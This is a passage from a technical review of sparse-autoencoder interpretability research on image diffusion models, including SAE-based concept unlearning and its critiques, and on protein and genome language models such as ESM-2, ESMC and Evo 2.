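| up.0.1 (enlarging half) | Colour, texture and style | Colour, material, background and style |

Changing features in the composition block by hand had strong effects, but the block rarely appeared in the counts, which surprised Surkov and colleagues. This may be because their test compared two images generated from the same starting noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same sentence about a bunny. The two images would largely share a composition, so composition features would seldom differ between them.

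To edit one image, they outlined the pig and the bunny with an image-segmentation tool and ranked the features by how much their share of the total strength differed between the outlines. While the model generated the image, they subtracted the top features of one animal and added those of the other. They did this for 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories, and measured how much each edited image differed from the original and how well it matched the new prompt.

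For the same amount of change to the image, SAE features gave a closer match than neurons did in every category except deleting an object. When Surkov and colleagues tried to delete an object, it often moved to another part of the picture instead. SAE features also outperformed a simpler method that copies the whole activation from one image to the other, though the researchers called that method highly effective, and the SAE edit came closer to it as they transferred more features. The SAE's advantage was finer control over how much to transfer.

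### Larger generators and text encoders

FLUX.1 is an image generator with 12 billion parameters, built as a transformer instead of a U-Net. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues trained SAEs on it in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), and at first more than 99% of the features were dead. Most of the variation in FLUX.1's activations lies along a few dozen directions, so an SAE could explain over 60% of the variance with features that described only those directions. When the team rescaled the activations to vary equally in all directions before training, the share of dead features fell below 30%.

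A vision-capable language model named the features. It received images with the active regions painted blue, wrote a description, and then judged whether other images fitted it. SAE features generally scored higher than neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely high. SAEs scored no better than a method that builds its dictionary from selected activations, uses much less compute and trains in minutes. By eye, that method's features mostly showed colours and textures, while the SAE's showed objects such as hats and faces. The automated score did not capture this difference, which matters for editing objects.

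Steering FLUX.1 worked only when the prompt was related to the feature. Steering with an anime-style feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering at every step left visible artifacts, so Shabalin and colleagues steered only at the first five of seven steps. Weakening a feature could remove small details at most, and it needed much more elaborate prompts than strengthening one.

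Other researchers attached SAEs to the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors for the generator. Kim and Ghadiyaram did this for SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1 in 2025, and Olson and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion the same way, using an automated search for attributes a person could understand. A text encoder runs only once per image, so the denoising steps cause no difficulty. But its features describe the prompt, and Shabalin and colleagues argue that they are less likely to show the concepts that the image-making part of the model uses.

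### Features across the denoising steps

Researchers who want features from the part of the model that generates the image have to decide how to handle its denoising steps. Some train a separate SAE for each step and then have to match features across the dictionaries, as they would for two different models.

Surkov and colleagues instead reused the dictionaries they had trained on SDXL Turbo's one-step images. The reconstructions still explained much of the variance when SDXL Turbo ran for four steps, and even when the original Stable Diffusion XL ran for 20. The active features also overlapped heavily from one step to the next, but small changes at each step could still leave a very different set of features active by the end.

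There is evidence that the step matters for other models. In *TIDE* (2025), which applies SAEs to transformer-based generators, the SAE receives the step number and adjusts each activation before encoding it. Training converged much faster as a result. The adjustment takes this form in *DifFRACT* (2026):

$$x' = x \odot (1 + a_t) + b_t$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are vectors learned for step $t$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *DifFRACT* applies transcoders to a version of FLUX.1. Transcoders are related to SAEs, but they predict a component's output from its input. Without the adjustment, the transcoders for the part of the model that processes text had twice the error, or needed several times as many active features.

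Later work built the denoising steps into the features themselves. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), each feature covers the whole run from noise to image and has its own course over time. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary for all the steps and several blocks, because separate dictionaries make it impossible to follow a feature from one block to another.

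### Removing a concept

Image generators can produce explicit images and copy the styles of living artists. Retraining a model on a cleaned dataset is expensive, so researchers look for ways to remove a concept from a trained model, a task they call concept unlearning or concept erasure. Most earlier methods change the model's weights. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) instead suppresses SAE features while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged.

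They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a benchmark called UnlearnCanvas, which covers 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. They trained one SAE for styles and one for objects, each on a block that earlier experiments had linked to that kind of content, with activations from all 50 denoising steps. To find the features for a concept $c$, they compared each feature's average strength $\mu_i$ on images with the concept and images without it. The score of feature $i$, calculated separately at every step, is

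$$s_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{not } c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{not } c)}$$

If a feature makes up 8% of the total strength on pictures of horses and 0.5% on other pictures, its score for horses is 0.075. Dividing by the totals keeps features that are strong on every picture from scoring highest. Only a few features scored high, and the method selected an average of 1.9 features per object.

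During generation, the SAE encodes the activation at each position in the picture. Wherever a selected feature is stronger than its average, the software changes its strength:

$$f_i' = \gamma_c\, \mu_i(c)\, f_i, \qquad \gamma_c < 0$$

The decoder then turns the edited features back into an activation for the rest of the network. If a feature has strength 3, its average on pictures of the concept is 2, and $\gamma_c$ is −1, the new strength is their product, −6. A negative strength pushes the activation in the opposite direction, whereas a strength of zero would only remove the feature's contribution. Cywiński and Deja used the same settings for every style but tuned them separately for each object.

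UnlearnCanvas scores removal and damage with image classifiers. If the target is horses, the removal score is the share of images from horse prompts that the classifier does not recognise as horses. Two retention scores measure how often the classifiers still recognise the other objects and the styles, respectively. SAeUron's competitors included SalUn, which retrains the weights most important to a concept; ESD, which fine-tunes the model away from it; SPM, which adds small layers to block it; and UCE, which uses a formula to rewrite the weights that connect text to image.

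| Method | Styles: average of three scores | Objects: removal | Objects: other objects kept | Objects: styles kept | Objects: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 97.85% | 84.23% | 90.05% | 76.78% | 83.69% |
| SalUn | 90.57% | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% | 94.28% |
| SPM | 79.22% | 71.25% | 90.79% | 81.65% | 81.23% |
| ESD | 91.17% | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% | 64.05% |
| UCE | 68.78% | 94.31% | 39.35% | 34.67% | 56.11% |

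Compared with nine other methods, SAeUron scored highest on styles, by more than six points, and second highest on objects, more than ten points behind SalUn. It needed less memory than any of them. One SAE could remove several concepts, while the other methods generally trained a new model for each. SAeUron slowed image generation by about 10%.

Cywiński and Deja took the competitors' scores from the UnlearnCanvas paper instead of running those methods themselves, though their method's lead on styles is large enough that this probably doesn't matter. A bigger advantage was training the SAEs on 81,600 prompts built from the benchmark's own objects and styles, though worded differently from the test prompts. They report lower accuracy on concepts missing from the SAE's training data, which is the situation someone would face when handling a new complaint about a copyrighted character in a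 general-purpose model.

Objects remained the weak point, and later researchers turned to labels. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to unsupervised SAEs, which often spread a concept over several features. Their SAE learns from the concept names in the prompts and ties each concept to one feature. It averaged 91.51% on objects, against 82.29% for SAeUron in their comparison, and cut the search for settings by 96.67%. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also uses concept labels, but lets each concept keep several features and trains different concepts to have different patterns.

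### The pictures behind the scores

The removal score is flawed because a picture of grey smears, which is not recognisable as a horse, counts as a successful removal. Cywiński and Deja also reported FID, a standard measure of overall image quality on which lower is better. SAeUron's 61.43 was almost the same as SalUn's 61.05, so these numbers did not suggest a problem.

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to flag images with artifacts such as large blank patches. It flagged 2% of images from the unmodified diffusion model, 57% from SAeUron and 49.8% from their own SAEmnesia. Among SAeUron's images with birds removed, it flagged 98%.

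Eighteen people then judged a subset of 150 images. By majority vote, 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images had artifacts, and none of the unmodified model's did. The automated rater flagged artifacts in 39.5% of the same SAEmnesia images, so the automated figures probably understate the damage.

Cassano and colleagues blame the negative multipliers. At the median setting for SAeUron, 27.6% of the values in the edited activations fell outside the distribution of the original ones, and many edited activations were far longer than any the network normally produces. As a result, the later layers received input unlike any they had received in training.

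Their alternative uses the SAE only to find the concept. Wherever the concept's features are active, the method replaces the activation with one from a random position in the same picture where those features are inactive, so every activation is one the model itself produced. They also replace the activations at immediately neighbouring positions, because without this step removal with SAeUron's features fell from 85.37% to 49.12%.

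| SAE | Removal, edited features | Removal, replaced patches | Artifacts, edited features | Artifacts, replaced patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.16% | 85.37% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65% | 91.37% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE (trained with labels) | 78.14% | 94.02% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE of Surkov and colleagues | 13.92% | 14.41% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

With replacement, the G-SAE averaged 95.33% on objects, slightly above SalUn. People preferred the pictures made with replacement to SAEmnesia's in 885 of the 927 comparisons where they had a preference.

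The SDXL Turbo SAE in the last row hardly removed any objects with or without replacement, so the edit can't be the only cause of failure. Surkov and colleagues trained that SAE on general image captions, while the other three were trained on the benchmark's concepts. The models and blocks also differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it fits the suspicion that detection works well partly because the SAEs were trained on the concepts being tested.

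Robustness also looked weaker on re-examination. Cywiński and Deja had reported that SAeUron lost very little accuracy when an attacker optimised a few extra words in the prompt to bring a concept back. Cassano and colleagues ran that attack on the benchmark's objects, with the same number of words and rounds of optimisation, and SAeUron's removal score fell from 83.7% to 34.2%. With replacement it fell to 28.3%. In *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), a newer SAE-based method resisted such attacks better than most, but came second to ConceptPrune, which simply sets the neurons associated with a concept to zero, although SAEs were supposed to provide better units than neurons. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally, in *What Remains After Concept Erasure*, that a model may still have a concept that no longer appears in its pictures.

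### Why it looked better than in language models

Researchers at Google DeepMind described unlearning in diffusion models as some evidence that SAEs could be useful, when similar uses in language models had been disappointing. Cassano and colleagues cite two of the disappointing results. In one, SAEs steered language models worse than simple baselines did. In the other, editing features to make a model refuse unsafe requests lowered its scores on unrelated tests, whichever features the researchers edited.

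The task explains part of the difference. The concepts in UnlearnCanvas are visible and named in the prompt, and an object usually occupies a limited part of the picture, whereas a language model can express the same knowledge in many different ways. Image generators also have blocks that specialise in style, which helps explain why SAeUron did best on styles. Cassano and colleagues measured artifacts only for objects, so their findings don't challenge the style result that Cywiński and Deja reported. SAeUron also did well at removing explicit content. On 4,703 images from a standard set of risky prompts, a detector found 743 exposed body parts in the unmodified model's pictures and 18 in SAeUron's.

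Differences in the tests probably explain the rest of the gap. Researchers usually check a language model for damage on a broad set of unrelated skills, while the retention scores in UnlearnCanvas cover only the same 70 objects and styles. None of the nine methods compared with SAeUron was a simple edit to the same activations, such as subtracting the average difference in activations between pictures with and without the concept. Simple baselines have outperformed SAEs in language models, and the closest equivalent to such a baseline in Surkov and colleagues' study did well. SAeUron's results therefore show that editing activations can compete with changing weights, at least on styles, but not that the edit needs an SAE.

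The same question applies to the replacement method. If the SAE only has to find the patches that contain a horse, and the concept names are available as labels, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained directly on the activations) is the obvious alternative. Cassano and colleagues compared four SAEs as detectors and got their best result from one trained with labels.

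## Protein language models, from late 2024

Protein researchers took up SAEs in November 2024, six months after Templeton and colleagues published theirs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Unlike language researchers, they had databases in which experts had recorded what specific parts of individual proteins do, so they could check a feature's name against a reference that predated the SAE.

### Proteins as text

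A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. They call each position in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. A domain is a stretch of the chain that folds and works as a unit. A binding site is a set of residues that holds another molecule, and a motif is a short pattern that recurs in many proteins.

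A protein language model treats residues as tokens. ESM-2, the model used in most of this research, is trained to predict hidden residues, about 15% of each sequence, from the rest (*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, 2026). Residues that touch in the folded protein often change together over evolution, so a model that predicts hidden residues well also learns about structure. ESMFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from ESM-2's activations.

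Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the protein database UniProt, records where binding sites, domains and chemical modifications occur in each sequence. Nobody has labeled a large body of ordinary text in this way, for instance by flagging every passage that involves deception.

### InterPLM

The first of these studies was *InterPLM*, by Simon and Zou (2024) at Stanford. They used a small version of ESM-2 with 8 million parameters and six layers, where each activation has 320 numbers. They ran 5 million protein sequences through it and trained 20 SAEs on each layer, each with 10,240 features and an L1 penalty but with different settings. For each layer, they kept the SAE whose features best matched Swiss-Prot.

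To match a feature to an annotation, they choose a threshold and treat the feature as active on every residue where its strength exceeds it. Two numbers then describe the match. Precision is the share of the feature's active residues that lie inside the annotated region, and recall is the share of the annotated region that the feature covers. The F1 score combines them and is high only when both are high:

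$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In an invented example, a feature is active on 80 residues, 60 of which lie inside a binding site of 100 residues. Precision is $60/80 = 0.75$, recall is $60/100 = 0.6$, and F1 is $0.9/1.35 \approx 0.67$.

Many features respond to a small part of a large annotated region, so Simon and Zou count a whole domain as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it. They still count precision residue by residue. One of their features is active on two fixed positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of residues long. On the 45 such domains in their test set, its precision is perfect, but its recall counted by residue is 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Counted by domain, its recall is 1. In the invented example, recall also rises to 1, and F1 rises to 0.86.

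The change is reasonable for a feature that detects one key position, but it makes a match much easier to get. Simon and Zou count a match when F1 exceeds 0.5. At full recall, this requires a precision of just over one third, so nearly two thirds of a feature's active residues can lie outside the region it supposedly represents.

The test used 433 Swiss-Prot concepts and 50,000 proteins. A match had to hold in both halves of the data, which guards against chance matches from trying so many combinations. In the best layer, SAE features had 2,548 matches and neurons had 46. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons 15.

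Part of the gap exists because a layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. The 46 neurons are 14% of the layer's 320. Simon and Zou write that Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20% of the features. The total of 2,548 is consistent with that only if it counts a feature once for each concept it matches, as their description of the method suggests. The number of concepts covered is therefore better evidence for SAEs than the number of matches.

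Simon and Zou also repeated Bricken and colleagues' control by training SAEs on ESM-2 with shuffled weights. These SAEs had hundreds of features for single amino acids but none that matched a biological concept, so the matches in the original model depend on what ESM-2 learned, not just on the size of the dictionary.

Even a feature with a high score can be mislabeled. Three features matched the barrel-shaped part of a family of bacterial transport proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to that family, while the other two were active on barrel-shaped proteins more generally.

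For features without a Swiss-Prot match, Simon and Zou used automated interpretation, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet proteins' database entries instead of passages of text. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual feature strengths was 0.72. However, Claude also had each new protein's name, family and function, and it predicted only how strongly the feature would activate, not where in the protein.

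### Missing annotations and steering

Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the database. One feature is active on a single residue in the Nudix box, a motif in a family of enzymes. Swiss-Prot labeled the motif in all but one of the proteins on which the feature was highly active, and InterPro, another protein database, lists a Nudix motif for that one. A second feature pointed to a protein-cutting domain that InterPro listed for one protein but Swiss-Prot did not. A third suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, though Simon and Zou write that this needs further validation.

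Simon and Zou also tested whether features affect the model's predictions. Collagen, the protein in tendons and skin, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features are active on such repeats. Simon and Zou gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and hid the residue three positions later. When they raised the three features on the visible glycine alone, the model gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position too. Raising features that respond to any glycine changed the prediction only at the edited position. In longer sequences, the effect of the repeat features continued through further repeats and faded by about the fifth.

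This result is better evidence of what a feature represents than a match with a label, because the edit changed a residue the researchers had not touched, in the way the feature's name predicts. But the pattern is about the simplest a protein can have. Simon and Zou chose it because success is easy to measure, and they tested only a few sequences.

### Families and structures

Three other groups posted SAEs for ESM-2 by March 2025. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) described theirs, InterProt, in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*. They found that ESM-2 represents a protein with a mixture of generic features and features specific to one protein family, a group of proteins with a common ancestor. According to the review *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), the family-specific features were most prominent in the early and middle layers.

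Adams and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE features to predict properties such as a protein's thermostability (how well it withstands heat) and its location in the cell. Some of the features the probes relied on corresponded to known causes of these properties. Others had no known function, and the researchers proposed that they might reflect unknown mechanisms.

Protein families make matches between features and annotations harder to interpret. Members of a family usually share binding sites and overall shape, so a feature that only recognises the family can match the annotation for any of these, just as Sharma's landing-gear feature could have represented the Boeing 737. *RumiFold* (2026), a paper on a language model that also predicts protein structures, reports a larger test with 8,714 protein-level concepts and 562 residue-level ones. In that test, 13.7% of one SAE's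 features had matches, compared with 1.1% of an untrained dictionary's. Most of the matching features detected a family or domain and were active on only a few residues of each member.

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) trained SAEs on the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, which the structure-prediction model ESMFold is built on. Their nested dictionaries did at least as well as L1 and TopK SAEs at preserving the model's predictions, including its structure predictions. The researchers also used the SAEs to steer properties of the predicted structure.

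Newer structure predictors are harder to decompose because they keep a vector for every pair of residues as well as one for each residue. A complex with 500 residues has 250,000 pairs, and an SAE trained on pairs would produce a separate list of features for each. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, worked on Boltz-2, which predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together. They compressed the pair vectors into a summary for each residue, trained one list of features $h_i$ on the summary and the residue's own vector, and reconstructed the vector for the pair $(i, j)$ as

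$$\hat{z}_{ij} = D^{\text{row}} h_i + D^{\text{col}} h_j + b$$

Each residue thus contributes one vector to all the pairs in its row and another to all the pairs in its column. The sum has no term that depends on both residues jointly, so it can't represent a property specific to one pair.

Migliorini and colleagues report the share of annotated concepts that some feature matched with an F1 of at least 0.5. They counted recall both residue by residue and, in the manner of Simon and Zou, for the complex as a whole:

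| | Recall counted per residue | Recall counted per complex |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | 0.8% | 19.7% |
| PairSAE, middle layer of Boltz-2 | 29.1% | 53.2% |
| PairSAE, last layer tested | 24.0% | 49.6% |

Changing only how recall is counted raises the neurons' score from 0.8% to 19.7%, so F1 scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers count recall the same way. The neurons also come from a different model than the SAE features, so the comparison doesn't show how much the SAE itself contributes. Comparing against neurons from Boltz-2 would have shown this.

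The researchers then used 291 of the 16,384 features to predict Boltz-2's estimates of how tightly a protein and a small molecule bind. The features explained 52.8% of the variance in these estimates, which may differ from real binding strengths. Most of the influential features were active on the small molecules, for which few annotations exist, so the researchers couldn't say what those features represented.

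### Training on the annotations

Biology has so many annotations that researchers can also use them to train the SAE. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) did this for the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2, a year before *ClasSAE* did something similar with image classes. It reserves one feature for each chosen concept and trains the rest without labels. A classifier learns from annotated proteins to predict which concepts are present, and each reserved feature uses a rescaled version of the classifier's direction for its concept. When the classifier predicts a concept, the method forces that concept's feature to be at least as strong as the average unlabelled feature, because the SAE otherwise tended to reconstruct the activation without it. Training also uses rules from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological functions, such as the rule that one function is a special case of another.

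Liu and colleagues compared the methods on predicting protein functions. Higher is better on all three measures:

| Method | Best F-score | Area under precision–recall curve | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.444 | 0.379 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.537 | 0.522 | 0.751 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.487 | 0.797 |

The ordinary SAE predicts function much less accurately than the linear probe, which suggests that it loses much of the activations' information about function. ProtSAE roughly equals the probe, which isn't surprising because its concept classifier is itself a linear probe with the added rules. When Liu and colleagues let the reconstruction error adjust the classifier's directions as well, reconstruction improved slightly but function prediction became much worse. At least in this model, the directions that best reconstruct activations differ from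 those that best match biologists' concepts.

ProtSAE could be more useful than a probe for steering. Liu and colleagues hid half the residues of seven proteins, raised the feature for a chosen function, and had the model fill in the gaps. The resulting proteins had predicted structures closer to those of natural proteins with that function than the outputs before the edit did. One resembled a natural protein annotated with the target function, although only 30% of their residues were the same. These results are computer predictions, and they don't show whether adding the probe's direction would have worked as well.

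### A dictionary for 6.8 billion proteins

The largest protein dictionary came from Biohub, a non-profit biomedical research organisation in California. In May 2026, Biohub released ESMC, a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, and a structure predictor, ESMFold2. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* lists TopK SAEs for every layer, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. The SAE that Biohub studied most is for layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter model and has 16,384 features, 64 of which are active on each residue.

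In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote descriptions of all 16,384 features and sorted them into 14 categories. The largest categories are structural motifs, with 3,096 features, and binding sites for small molecules, with 2,984.

Biohub also computed the features for about 6.8 billion proteins and published them as the *ESM Atlas*. Biologists usually look for a protein's relatives by comparing sequences, which fails when the sequences have diverged too far or when two proteins evolved the same function independently. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* describes how biologists can instead use the atlas to search for proteins with similar features, even if no database has annotated the protein.

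Hu and colleagues used the dictionary to predict what enzymes do. Standard codes divide enzymes into seven main classes and then into narrower groups. They trained a simple classifier on four fifths of a set of 4,868 microbial enzymes in 161 groups, using only which SAE features were most active in each protein. Its top prediction was correct for 78.9% of the remaining proteins. BLASTp, the standard tool, finds a known protein with a similar sequence and copies its label. It scored 80.5%. When the classifier also used how strongly the features were active, its score rose to 85.6%.

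The SAE classifier's advantage over BLASTp depends on the 12.6% of test proteins for which BLASTp found no relative. When BLASTp did find one, the right group was among its top five guesses about 95% of the time. For the proteins where it found none, the SAE classifier's top five included the right group 62.1% of the time, which is useful if further tests confirm it.

Hu and colleagues' exact figures are doubtful. They report that the SAE classifier's top five predictions included the right group for 88.5% of all test proteins, but for 65.6% of the proteins least similar to the training set, which make up 61% of the test. Even with no errors on the rest, the overall figure could not exceed 79%. The benchmark also lacks a classifier trained directly on ESMC's activations, so it can't show whether the SAE helped. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such a classifier might well have done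 better.

In a harder test, Hu and colleagues left out each of 60 groups in turn and had classifiers predict only the main class of its members. The SAE classifier was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a classifier using three-letter fragments of the sequence and 14.3% for guessing. The most informative features for each class were sensible. For hydrolases, which use water to break chemical bonds, the top feature's description mentions the three-residue arrangement that cuts the bonds in many of these enzymes.

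### Known biology and new biology

Most of these results show that SAEs recover known biology. A feature that matches a Swiss-Prot annotation isn't a discovery, because someone had already recorded the annotation. The missing Nudix label is closer to a discovery, but InterPro already had it, so the feature only identified a gap in Swiss-Prot.

New biology would have to come from the features that match no database annotation. There are many of these, and the databases have many gaps. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, which uses an SAE to find motifs without labels, notes that experts had added only about 350 motifs to a leading motif database by 2025. But an unmatched feature may represent something well known that Swiss-Prot doesn't record, or a statistical pattern of no biological interest. Telling these possibilities apart requires a prediction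 that an experiment could disprove.

In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026), Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga studied nanobodies, small antibody fragments that drug developers want to withstand heat. They fine-tuned ESM-2 on 522 nanobodies with measured melting temperatures, then trained an SAE like Simon and Zou's on the new model's activations. The features linked to high melting temperatures highlighted known stabilising residues and some uncharacterised ones. The researchers then simulated mutating selected residues, and the results supported their suggestions about them.

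The most concrete predictions from these studies, and the checks on them so far, are:

| Prediction from a feature | Study | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A Nudix motif that Swiss-Prot lacks | Simon and Zou | InterPro lists it |
| A protein-cutting domain that Swiss-Prot lacks | Simon and Zou | InterPro lists it |
| Binding sites in bacterial enzymes that transfer sugars | Simon and Zou | None |
| New stabilising residues in nanobodies | Murakami and colleagues | Computer simulation |

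None of these features led to a prediction that a laboratory later confirmed, though a confirmed case may exist elsewhere in a large and recent literature. Researchers in the field have also been cautious. In MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, Onkar Gujral, first author of a 2025 study of protein SAEs, said people might learn new biology from these models once the models are much more powerful.

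Hu and colleagues list 169,859 groups of uncharacterised proteins that may be enzymes. They found these groups by searching for keywords in the names of known domains, not by using SAE features, and nobody has tested the proteins. Biohub tested its small designed proteins in the laboratory, and between 36% and 88% bound to their targets, which included several proteins involved in cancer. Its researchers designed them with ESMFold2, and Biohub doesn't credit any SAE feature with a part in the designs.

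## Genome and single-cell models, from 2025

Three months after Simon and Zou published their protein features, researchers had trained SAEs on a model of DNA. DNA is a chain of four chemical bases, written A, C, G and T. Some stretches encode proteins, others control when a gene is active, and others are remnants of viruses. A genome model can learn patterns in all of these, but its features are hard to name. If a feature responds to twenty passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, a reader can guess what it represents, but even a biologist can tell very little from twenty strings of A, C, G and T.

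### The Evo 2 dictionary

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released Evo 2, a language model that treats each DNA base as a token and learns to predict the next one. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. They trained the larger on 9.3 trillion unlabelled bases from all the main branches of life. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks, trained SAEs on the smaller version.

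Goodfire's main SAE for Evo 2 is a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features, eight times the length of the activation, and an average of 64 features active on each base. It was trained on 1 billion activations, half from prokaryotes (bacteria and other simple cells without a nucleus) and half from eukaryotes (organisms such as plants, fungi and animals). A second SAE was trained only on eukaryotic DNA. Goodfire tried several layers and chose layer 26 of 32, which had the most interesting biological features at first look. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* tentatively suggests that such a late layer worked best because a model that predicts one of only four letters may need just a few layers to turn the patterns it has found into a prediction. Goodfire and the Arc Institute published the SAE as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed* so other researchers could test the same features.

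### Starting from the concept

Brixi and colleagues mostly started with a concept that biologists had already annotated and looked for features that were active on it and inactive nearby, rather than starting with a feature and trying to name it. They call this contrastive feature search. In its simplest form, it subtracts each feature's average strength outside the annotated regions from its average strength inside them. This removes features that are strong everywhere, such as one that responds to bacterial DNA in general. Cywiński and Deja used the same subtraction for image generators.

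The search for exons used a stricter version. In eukaryotes, the parts of a gene that end up in its final RNA message are called exons, and the stretches between them, which the cell cuts out, are called introns. For each feature, Brixi and colleagues computed

$$\sum_i f_i\,(4m_i - 3)$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's strength at base $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the base belongs to the annotated element and 0 otherwise. Strength inside the element counts once in the feature's favour, and strength outside counts three times against it. A feature therefore scores above zero only if more than three quarters of its total strength falls inside. They ran this on 50 segments of human chromosome 1, kept the 20 best features from each, and inspected the most frequent ones by eye.

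Brixi and colleagues also introduced mutations into human protein-coding sequences and listed the 20 features that responded most to each kind. One kind was the frameshift. Cells read protein-coding DNA three bases at a time, so deleting a single base shifts the reading of everything after it and usually ruins the protein. They kept the features that appeared on the lists for both frameshifts and premature stop signals, and discarded any that also appeared on the lists for milder mutations. Three features remained, and they studied one of them further. Comparing a sequence with its mutated copy is cleaner than comparing two regions of a genome, because the two copies differ only in the mutation.

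For transcription factors, proteins that bind DNA to switch genes on or off, the researchers again started from the features. In 1,000 human promoters (the stretches just before genes), they collected the 31 bases around each position where a feature was active and looked for a shared pattern. They then compared the patterns with a database of known binding sites.

| Features for | Where the researchers searched | What they compared the features with |
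|---|---|---|
| Prophages (viral DNA inside a bacterial genome) | 100 microbial genomes | Other stretches of the same genomes, and scrambled DNA |
| Helices and sheets, two common shapes within proteins | All coding sequences of the bacterium *E. coli* | Predicted protein structures |
| Exons, introns and their boundaries | Human chromosome 1 | 1,000 human genes and one woolly mammoth gene |
| Frameshifts and premature stops | 100 mutated human sequences | 500 other mutated sequences |
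| Transcription-factor binding sites | 1,000 human promoters | A database of known binding patterns |

### How good the matches are

Goodfire says it checked many of the features with Simon and Zou's lenient, domain-level F1 score. Arc Institute says that many features in its *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a public viewer for about 100 bacterial genomes, have very high F1 scores.

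For exons, Brixi and colleagues counted every base, which is stricter, but they adjusted some targets after seeing what the features did. They searched for an exon-start feature using the first 50 bases of each exon, then scored it on the first 25 because it tended to be active there. For exon ends, they searched with the last 50 bases and scored on the very last one. These scores therefore measure how well each feature matches the stretch it already seemed to mark. For the frameshift feature, they counted any activity within 100 bases after the mutation as correct.

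Brixi and colleagues also applied the exon features to the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data, and concluded that the features are robust and generalise. But they tested only one gene, and they took its exon positions from the African elephant, whose genome was in the training data.

The Evo 2 paper's wording became more cautious between preprint and publication. The abstract of the 2025 preprint claimed that Evo 2 "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features." The peer-reviewed version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), claims only that it learns representations associated with such features.

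Steering could be especially useful for DNA models, because they can't be given instructions in English. The Arc Institute's viewer page presents the SAE as a way to generate specific DNA sequences, but Goodfire described only early signs of success and called steering Evo 2 considerably more complex than steering a language model. Brixi and colleagues designed DNA with chosen regions open or closed to the cell's machinery by having Evo 2 propose many continuations and using two other models to pick the best, without steering any SAE feature. The peer-reviewed paper reports that experiments confirmed such patterns.

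### The prophage feature on other genomes

The prophage feature, number 19746, is the most thoroughly tested. Prophages come from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Many bacteria also store snippets of phage DNA, called spacers, between copies of a repeated sequence in a part of their genome called a CRISPR array. The feature is active on both the prophages and the spacers in *E. coli*.

Brixi and colleagues tested whether Evo 2 had memorised phage DNA. Scrambling the spacers did not change the feature's pattern, but replacing the repeats with scrambled sequences that all differed from one another made it disappear. When they used one scrambled sequence for every repeat, the feature was missing only on the first two spacers, presumably because the model can recognise a new repeat only after it has occurred a few times. They concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and has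 not memorised them. But the feature's activity in the array depends on the repeats and not on anything viral in the spacers, so "prophage" is only a rough name for what it detects.

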